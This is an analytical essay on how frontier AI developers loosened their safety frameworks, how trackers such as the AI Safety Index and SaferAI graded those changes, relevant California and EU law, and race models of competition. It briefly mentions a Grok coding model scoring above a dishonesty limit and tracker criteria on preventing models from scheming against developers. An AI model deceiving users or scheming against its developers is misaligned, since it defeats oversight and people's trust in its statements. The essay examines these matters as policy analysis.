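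Discretion let both companies respond to dangers their frameworks did not cover, but it also makes their conduct hard to predict. After reading Anthropic's first filing in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would not slow down on its own and would insist that the whole industry do so. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. It could have gone ahead without breaking a promise, and it can end its pause on releases whenever it judges its filters good enough.

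Firm commitments can also fail. Anthropic has promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse. But in August, according to ai.rud.is, it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that provide some of that protection.

The November determination is an early test of Karnofsky's main argument for version 3.0, that Anthropic would judge its models more honestly if declaring a threshold crossed no longer forced it to pause. Anthropic did declare its threshold met early, based on forecasts and before it thought any released model had crossed it. But in August, under the same lenient rules, it had told the public less than it told METR about how close it was to the threshold. By November it was also about to sell shares, and because a company that hides a known risk from investors can be sued, it had a reason to disclose regardless of what its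 safety policy required.

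## How do outside trackers judge the revisions?

Outside trackers, the organisations and researchers who grade or record developers' safety commitments, have criticised most of the larger loosenings, but their scores barely fell afterwards, and one rose. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework in the AI Safety Index went from C+ in winter 2025 to B- in summer 2026, even though the company withdrew its pause commitment during that time. The main reason scores barely fell is that a pause commitment is only one of many things the trackers grade.

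### What each tracker measures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index about twice a year. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks, testing, governance and harm that products have already caused.

SaferAI, which criticised version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, scores only the text of the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most harm it will accept from each risk, for example as a number of deaths. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment, and a firm promise scores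 higher than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more checked the scores. The team published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

The totals were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, but a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 51%. Stelling and colleagues wrote their paper because two papers from 2024 had proposed criteria for grading frameworks but had not applied them.

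AI Lab Watch (2025), which Stein-Perlman runs, mostly grades conduct. In July 2025 it gave 27% of the weight to testing models for dangerous abilities, 21% to preventing models from scheming against their developers, and 14% to helping safety research. The rest went to preventing misuse, preparing for extreme security, sharing information about risk, and planning. Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. About 21 of Anthropic's 27 points came from testing and safety research, so a change in the wording of its policy would hardly have affected its total. Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, a week before Google published the version of its framework that no longer mentioned a hold on development. His written comments on particular revisions are more useful than these scores for judging loosening.

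METR compares the frameworks but does not grade them. Its report *Common Elements*, first published in August 2024, sets excerpts from the frameworks side by side and counts how many frameworks contain each of nine elements. By December 2025, all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models and eleven described security for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds and only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing.

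Readers can use the excerpts to compare wording, but the counts can hide a loosening. METR listed Google DeepMind among the eight developers with conditions for halting development, citing version 3.0 of its framework. One of the Index's reviewers said Google had "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments. METR had grounds for its entry, because version 3.0 still made adequate security a condition of further development. But version 3.0 dropped the earlier explicit hold, and a count of elements treats both versions the same.

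The Midas Project's Watchtower site records individual changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

| Tracker | What it judges | Who judges | Main evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Frameworks, conduct, research and disclosure | Seven outside experts | Public documents, news reports and a company survey | About twice a year |
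| SaferAI | The text of frameworks | Its own researchers | The frameworks alone | Irregularly since October 2024 |
| AI Lab Watch | Mostly conduct | Stein-Perlman | Public information | Last updated in September 2025 |
| METR's *Common Elements* | Which elements a framework contains | METR's staff | The frameworks alone | Several versions since August 2024 |
| Watchtower | Policy changes and apparent breaches | The Midas Project | Policies, safety reports and companies' answers | As cases arise |

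### The Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of the Index in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June on nine companies. The seven reviewers were the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. They worked from 37 indicators and decided for themselves how much weight to give each one. Not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

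| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
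| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a framework. Reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed and gave the company credit for its threat modelling and for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but they found fault with all five. Few thresholds were numerical, so the public could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's board had no stated power over releases.

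The existential safety grade covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer argued that "detection is not prevention" and objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

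The institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause attracted the most attention. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported as "moving the goalposts". The institute's summary also says that reviewers in general thought the practice had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed findings attribute that judgment to one reviewer, who was discussing only Anthropic's retreat.

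None of the four companies replied in Axios' report, but Mistral did. It argued that the Index penalises developers who release their models' weights, because those developers' customers decide how to fine-tune a model and which safety controls to add. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had never published the framework it promised at Seoul.

### Did scores fall when developers loosened their texts?

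The last two editions of the Index are the best test because one came out before Anthropic withdrew its commitment and the other came out after. The winter grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Framework changes between the editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, then C+ | C+, then B- | D, then D+ | Withdrew the pause commitment; added Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
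| OpenAI | C+, then C | C+, then C+ | D, then D+ | None |
| Google DeepMind | C, then C | C+, then C | D, then D | Mostly tightened, in version 3.1 |

If these grades measured loosening, Anthropic's framework grade should have fallen and Google's should have risen. Both moved the other way.

Changes to the indicators cannot explain this. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both new indicators belong to the area on current harms, so they could affect a company's overall grade but not its grade for safety frameworks.

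A change of panel might explain some of the change in grades. Trager was new, and with so few graders, one person could move an average across a grade boundary. Letter grades also make small changes look larger. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, so a framework score could rise from C+ to B- with a gain of a few hundredths of a point. OpenAI's overall fall from C+ to C may be just as small, since it missed a C+ by 0.02. In one passage, the institute gives OpenAI a C+ for the same score.

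The most likely explanation is that reviewers were grading the whole document. Version 3.0 contained less about stopping but more about reporting, sabotage and outside review, so a reviewer could deplore the first change and still think the framework better than its rivals. The indicators make this more likely, because they cover how a company identifies, measures, treats and governs risk, and none is devoted to whether it keeps earlier promises. Reviewers may also have been late to account for Google's removal of its hold on development, which happened before the winter edition came out.

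The overall grade is even less sensitive, because frameworks count for only a sixth of it. If the panel had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a whole letter, the company's overall score would have dropped from 2.66 to about 2.49, still a C+. With an F for its framework, worth zero points, Anthropic would still have earned a C overall.

Larger changes elsewhere in the Index had little to do with revised frameworks. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from D to F. Reviewers failed it on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. For the first time since the Index began, xAI also did not return the institute's survey, so reviewers had less information. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and its new framework may have helped, since reviewers praised the added detail.

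SaferAI's ratings should be more sensitive to revisions because they now cover only the text of the frameworks, but SaferAI changed its method after the first round. The first ratings, in October 2024, drew on every public document a company had issued. They used a scale on which a company needed more than 4 out of 5 for "strong" risk management, according to SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported the second set, SaferAI was using percentages, 65 criteria and the frameworks alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in the first round. This does not show that their frameworks had weakened, because the narrower evidence alone would have lowered the scores of companies that publish a lot of research and test results.

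Comparing the July scores with those of December is safer:

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | New framework in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Yes, version 3.0 |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Yes, the August 2025 version |

Anthropic's score fell by one point even though the text of its framework had not changed, so xAI's two-point fall is not much larger than the ordinary variation between rounds. Google's total did not change.

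On individual criteria, Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's marks for defining its thresholds, stating how much risk it would accept, monitoring whether safeguards still worked, and naming the bodies that make decisions. They lowered xAI's marks for outside testing and for reporting to law enforcement, where xAI had changed "would" to "may". They noted that neither company had clearly justified these changes. So SaferAI did detect the loosening, but the totals didn't show it. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a fall from 50% to 25% on one of them would lower a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points. Google probably offset its lower marks by adding harmful manipulation to its framework, which made it the only developer to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI looks for.

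Stelling and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast for one of the reductions. They write that version 2.0 of Google's framework had no provision for justifying a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. That is literally right, but version 2.0 had a different clause about competitors, so Google had replaced one kind of dependence on rivals with another.

The December scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so they do not show how SaferAI's method would rate the largest loosening.

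### Good texts and poor compliance

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well on its framework and then ignore it, and that they check whether a process is present, not how good it is. A developer could earn high marks for its thresholds while setting them so high that they are never triggered. The Index covers more of what companies do, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that its scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

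Gallagher describes several cases that trackers would miss if they scored only a framework's text. A week after xAI set its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher found this exception hard to defend because a model that acts on its own may be more dangerous if it lies. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

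The second case concerns OpenAI, whose framework calls for protections against misaligned models once a model rates High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to get that rating. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the rule only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

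Google's case is less certain. On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new risk assessment when a model's abilities grow materially. When the Midas Project asked for one, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing assessment applied. The spokesperson added that further tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

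Trackers may also be grading the wrong document. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, but it is the one with legal force. Stelling and colleagues knew of both and scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. That was a reasonable choice for comparing ambitions, but Anthropic's leading score is therefore for a document that regulators may be unable to enforce.

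### Are the trackers reliable?

Outside trackers get most of their evidence from the companies they judge. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot assess how well a company protects its model weights and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its 2026 survey. A company will therefore score too high if its documentation is better than its practices, and too low if its documentation is worse.

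The trackers also rely on one another. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, along with much of the evidence it shows its reviewers, who do their own grading. It also takes part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. All three rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would provide.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch still disagree about other companies. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google 21% and Meta 5%. The results differ so much because Meta wrote more explicit commitments on threat modelling and monitoring, while Google did more testing and published more safety research. Both rankings are valid, but only SaferAI's measures in any depth what a company has promised.

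Small differences in any of these rankings deserve little weight. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people could place a passage in different bands, and their own figures are not fully consistent. In their results, they report governance scores of 35% for OpenAI and 38% for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, but in their discussion they report 39% and 42%.

Some trackers also have a stake in the outcome. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its panellists share its concerns. Two indicators in its Index are whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. They are among ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights they would make up about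 a thirtieth of the overall score. The institute also uses the Index to press for change, and recommends that Anthropic restore the pause commitment it withdrew.

The Midas Project argues for minimum standards that companies do not write themselves. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ratings. METR originally proposed if-then commitments, and it advised Anthropic on its policy.

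These interests matter less when readers can check a claim themselves. Anyone can check quotations from two versions of a framework, and SaferAI publishes its reasons so that readers can reach a different score. Readers must take much more on trust when a letter grade is averaged from confidential judgments. Campaigning groups may also be the ones motivated enough to compare long documents line by line, which is how outsiders find changes that developers leave out of their own lists.

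Scrutiny may have prompted some improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and Anthropic did so within a year. METR examines the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Reports as well as policy texts, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In both cases Anthropic improved its disclosure, or was expected to, but did not bind itself to stop anything.

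### Why outsiders disagreed about Anthropic's version 3.0

Informed readers of version 3.0 agreed about what Anthropic had removed but disagreed in their verdicts. A reviewer for the Index thought the retreat had damaged safety frameworks in general. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left on releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument but judges for itself whether the argument is good. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. Stelling and colleagues did not score version 3.0, but cited it as an example of a company explaining a change in public, in contrast to Google and xAI.

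Much of the disagreement comes from comparing version 3.0 with different things. The Index's reviewer compared it with Anthropic's earlier promise, while Williams and Freund compared it with what they thought Anthropic would have done under the old policy, which was probably not to pause. If they were right, Anthropic gave up little and the new reports were a gain. But if there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have kept its promise, the reports do not make up for losing it. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to decide whether to pause, so we cannot tell from the record who was right.

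Williams and Freund also valued disclosure more than Mowshowitz did. They thought Anthropic's Risk Reports gave outsiders something to examine, while he saw little value in an explanation that the company itself evaluates. Both positions are consistent with the Index, which praised Anthropic's openness and asked the company to restore its pause commitment.

A third difference concerns the effect of Anthropic's withdrawal on other companies. Williams and Freund feared that others would treat it as an excuse, and the Index's reviewer thought the damage had already spread. But OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Google had dropped its hold by that September, well before Anthropic's announcement. Of the other three companies that the institute accused of weakening their pledges, only Meta rewrote its rule after that announcement, and its new wording is ambiguous. xAI adopted a firmer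 rule on development four months after Anthropic gave up its own. Anthropic's retreat may have made people trust every developer's promises less, but it came too late to explain most of the loosening in the other frameworks.

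## Did competition cause the loosening?

Competition best explains the clauses about rivals and Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause, a small but important group of changes. It explains much less about the changes to tests, thresholds and lists of risks. While the race was still close, developers also tightened some rules and, in late 2026, slowed some of their own work.

The hypothesis is that a developer whose rivals are closing in gives up safeguards it would otherwise keep. Loosening a framework during a close race does not prove this, because the developer might have done the same with a long lead. No leading developer has had a long and secure lead since the frameworks began, so nobody can compare the two situations directly. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends on whether the mechanism makes sense and whether other causes would have produced a different record.

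### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of how competition can reduce safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing.

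Suppose two hypothetical developers have an enmity of 0.5, so each values the other's success half as much as its own. The leader has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.8, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by cutting its own to just under 0.5. Its expected payoff is then about 0.5, compared with 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, if it lets the leader win. So the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut too.

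The undercutting stops when the leader's safety falls to 0.2. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.1. It can get 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which here gives 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The leader wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. If the follower's capability were only 0.3, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

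The result also depends on what the developers know. A developer that knows only its own capability has to guess how close its rival is. In this example, its best safety level is its capability divided by 1.5, which is 0.6 for the leader however far behind the follower is. If neither developer knows even its own capability, and any level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, neither gains by cutting safety. A cut of 0.01 would raise a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the cut would also make a win riskier, and because the developer already has an even chance of winning, that subtracts 0.005.

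| What each developer knows | Close race (0.9 against 0.8): safety of leader and follower | Chance of disaster | Clear lead (0.9 against 0.3): safety of leader and follower | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 and 1 | 0% | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| Only its own | 0.6 and 0.53 | 40% | 0.6 and 0.2 | 40% |
| Both | 0.2 and 0.1 | 80% | 1 and 1 | 0% |

Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 0% if the developers know neither capability, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know both. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that ignorance is safest, and that at high enmity full knowledge is usually the most dangerous condition. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five developers instead of two, the chance of disaster under full knowledge rises from 42% to 67%. These percentages illustrate the incentives and are not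 forecasts, since the model has a single winner and a single round.

Later work complicates the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, plausibly because each will hold back only while it can see the other doing the same. This kind of conditional restraint is impossible in a single round. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

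People behave somewhat like the developers in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the mechanism, though the participants had no employees, regulators or reputation to consider.

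The model covers precautions, and a framework is only a promise to take them, but the model may help explain why an unconditional promise is hard to keep in a close race. If the leader in the example committed to a safety level of 0.6, the follower could cut its own level to just under 0.5 and win. The leader would do better to promise 0.6 only if its lead is at least 0.3 or the follower promises the same. Anthropic's 2026 appendix on competitors has nearly the same structure: the company promises to delay if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors all have strong safeguards.

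### What else could have caused it?

At least five other causes could have produced looser frameworks. They overlap, but each should have left somewhat different traces:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rivals closed in | Developers drop the promises that would slow them most, and copy one another's retreats |
| Early promises were unworkable | Developers drop rules they could not meet and replace them with workable ones of similar strictness |
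| Evaluation science fell short | Changes cluster in thresholds and test schedules, and judgment replaces numbers |
| Politics turned against regulation | Loosening follows the turn, and reverses when governments become readier to act |
| Investors and revenue mattered more | Developers weaken the rules that delay sales, whether or not a rival is close |
| Promises became legal liabilities | Loosening follows new laws, and developers delete precise rules or move them into documents the law does not cover |

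The legal explanation needs some background, because the laws treat changing a framework very differently from breaching one.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

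California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that breaches its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification", so the developer initially decides whether a change needs a justification.

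These provisions don't stop a developer from weakening its framework. It can withdraw a promise, do what the promise forbade the next day, and publish its reasons within the month. If it breaks a promise that is still in the framework, it can be fined. A developer that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a reason to change the text first, and every developer has a reason to avoid precise commitments. The law does make it riskier to change a framework without disclosing it. Had it applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to justify any material change, including the ones it left out of its list.

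The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more of a company that signs it. Whenever the company updates its safety framework, it must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. It must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. After putting a model on the market, it must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, including any failures to follow it and the reasons for them.

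The Code also limits what a company may change. A signatory must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art" and may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again before proceeding. The company still defines what is acceptable, but for the main risks it must use measurable tiers and leave a safety margin. A European company, or an American one selling in Europe, could therefore loosen its framework but could not simply delete its rule on when to stop.

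Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. A developer that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when this helps to reduce risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the public may see much less than the regulator does.

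Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework and its voluntary ones in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the post introducing the framework, Anthropic wrote that the policy would remain voluntary and would describe best practice even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. The separation lets the company set ambitious goals without being fined for missing them. It also means that, on Anthropic's reading, the company could withdraw its commitment to pause without changing the framework that the law covers.

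Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or cyber operations, and Anthropic gave no reason for removing them. The separate compliance framework it published two months earlier may help to explain the removal. That framework covers all of these risks, so Anthropic had not stopped assessing them altogether.

In the same post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments "as competition intensifies". The post shows that Anthropic already regarded competition as a threat to voluntary promises two months before it abandoned its best-known commitment, citing competition. Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it at length, so this was not the quiet abandonment it had warned against.

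### When did each developer move?

The legal explanation fails for the earliest changes. Anthropic added its footnote on rivals in October 2024, Google softened its commitment to pause development in February 2025, and OpenAI rewrote its framework that April. All three changes came before the final European code and more than eight months before SB 53 took effect. The legal explanation also fits the loosening of Anthropic's pause commitment poorly, because the company had already moved its legal obligations to another document. Anthropic still had some legal exposure, since SB 53 also forbids developers from making misleading statements in any document or setting about how they manage catastrophic risk.

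xAI fits the legal explanation better. In June 2026, after both laws applied, it deleted its two numerical limits, which anyone could have used to show a breach, and adopted a rule on stopping that closely follows the European code. So regulation probably prompted xAI to add the rule while also giving it a reason to remove the numbers.

Politics cannot explain the first changes. Anthropic published its footnote before the presidential election of November 2024, and Google published its softer text two weeks after Donald Trump took office, so the new administration had little time to influence it. The political climate is a more plausible influence on Anthropic's decision in February 2026, when the company complained that Washington was prioritizing competitiveness.

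The government then became much more willing to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting releases of frontier models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that called for embedded evaluators across the industry, meaning outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. If hostile politics had been the main cause of the loosening, developers might have begun to restore their old promises, but none has restored an explicit promise to pause. This is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because the restrictions came with few published rules and gave developers little assurance that their rivals would face the same limits.

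Competition does not easily explain the timing either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a race in which American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If they have been that close for years, closeness alone cannot explain why Anthropic gave up its commitment in February 2026 and not a year earlier. Early in the race, a promise to pause at some future threshold imposed almost no burden. By 2026, keeping it was likely to be harder, because Anthropic expected its models to reach the next thresholds soon and had no way to build the required security in time without stopping.

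Competition and unworkable promises therefore seem to be two parts of one explanation. Security against state attackers was hard to achieve, so keeping the promise would have meant a long pause, which would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals. If Anthropic had been several years ahead, it might have accepted the delay. It might also have dropped the promise even without rivals if it had no prospect of ever meeting the standard.

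### Did developers follow one another down?

If developers were copying each other, one loosening should soon have led to similar ones elsewhere. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all added text to their frameworks that linked their own safeguards to those of other developers. Three such changes in six months may well reflect imitation, or at least a shared worry. They are the clearest evidence for competition in the record, because the developers wrote their concern about rivals into the rules.

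The rules on stopping show no such sequence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists new framework versions from five developers that year: OpenAI in April, Anthropic in May, Meta in July, xAI in August and Google in September. Only Google used its revision to remove a hold on development. Anthropic withdrew its commitment five months later, and none of the other four clearly weakened its rules on stopping after that.

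A developer's position in the race also doesn't reliably predict whether it loosened its framework. In the experiment, players who had fallen behind took more risks. Yet Meta and xAI, which have usually trailed the other three developers, both adopted stricter language in 2026 than in their first texts. Anthropic made the largest single retreat while it was one of the leaders, though the retreat was so large partly because its 2023 promise had been the most demanding.

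Many of the other changes have little to do with rivals. Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing the old deadline by three days, which fits the view that its early rules were unworkable. Weak evaluation science could explain why Google removed figures from its thresholds and why OpenAI moved threats it found hard to measure into research categories. However, weak tests do not determine whether a developer should tighten or loosen its framework. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, it strengthened its safeguards. Nine months later, it gave ambiguous tests as one reason for abandoning its pause commitment. Poor tests forced Anthropic to make both decisions, but the second also reflected the disadvantages of caution.

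### Money, and what the developers said

Revenue is difficult to separate from competition as an explanation. A developer that withholds a model can lose customers only if another company sells something similar, and investors compare developers with one another. The two explanations can be distinguished only where a developer could earn more by weakening a rule that rivals do not affect, or where it accepts a loss despite close rivals.

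There is limited evidence that revenue drove the loosening. If sales were decisive, developers should have weakened their release rules first, because an unreleased product earns nothing. Google instead dropped its hold on development and made its conditions for release firmer. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though he has an interest in saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

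Companies' statements about rivals deserve some caution. Blaming competition sounds better than saying they wanted the money, so they have a motive to do it whatever their real reasons were. Anthropic's statements are still some evidence, because they came with specific rules that depend on competitors. OpenAI's clause on rivals is also such a rule, but when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it said only that the risk did not meet its criteria. Google and xAI gave almost no explanation for removing their firmer wording, so their statements cannot establish whether competition was the cause.

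By mid-2026, both leading American start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI, were saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wanted developers to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. People who thought their own company could safely slow down alone would have had less need to ask for coordination.

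### Why slow down in a close race?

The voluntary delays of late 2026 fit the simple race model worst. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, which would use up at least half its lead if its closest rival was three months behind. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. In the model, a developer with a narrow lead would instead have spent less on safety.

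Growing danger may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the months when their models reached their most serious thresholds. A developer that fears a catastrophe from its own next model has less to gain from winning, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model high risk ends the race. The 2013 model does not easily explain the slowdowns, because the danger in it comes only from the precautions that teams choose to skip.

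Competition can also reward caution, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Anthropic also reports that some competitors have built classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. OpenAI modelled its Safeguards Reports partly on Anthropic's. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and that a leading company that raises others' standards also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to join both races, and he considers Anthropic's own standard far too low.

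The delay may also have had a political purpose. Amodei announced it in an essay proposing legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes that essay as the second part of a September essay calling for a slowdown. A company that asks lawmakers to slow everyone down is more persuasive if it has slowed down first. Whichever motive mattered most, closeness to rivals did not determine what Anthropic did.

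Google's new rules on manipulation and its reviews at lower thresholds also fit poorly with competition as the cause. But neither change required Google to stop training, and a developer facing competition can more easily accept duties to test, report and review than a duty to stop. Four of the five developers strengthened their disclosure rules, which fits this account.

### Weaker promises or weaker practice?

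There is strong evidence that developers weakened their promises, because anyone can compare the texts, but much weaker evidence that competition made them less careful in practice. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards when it withdrew its commitment to pause. No developer is known to have used a competitor clause. OpenAI adopted expensive monitoring that its framework did not require.

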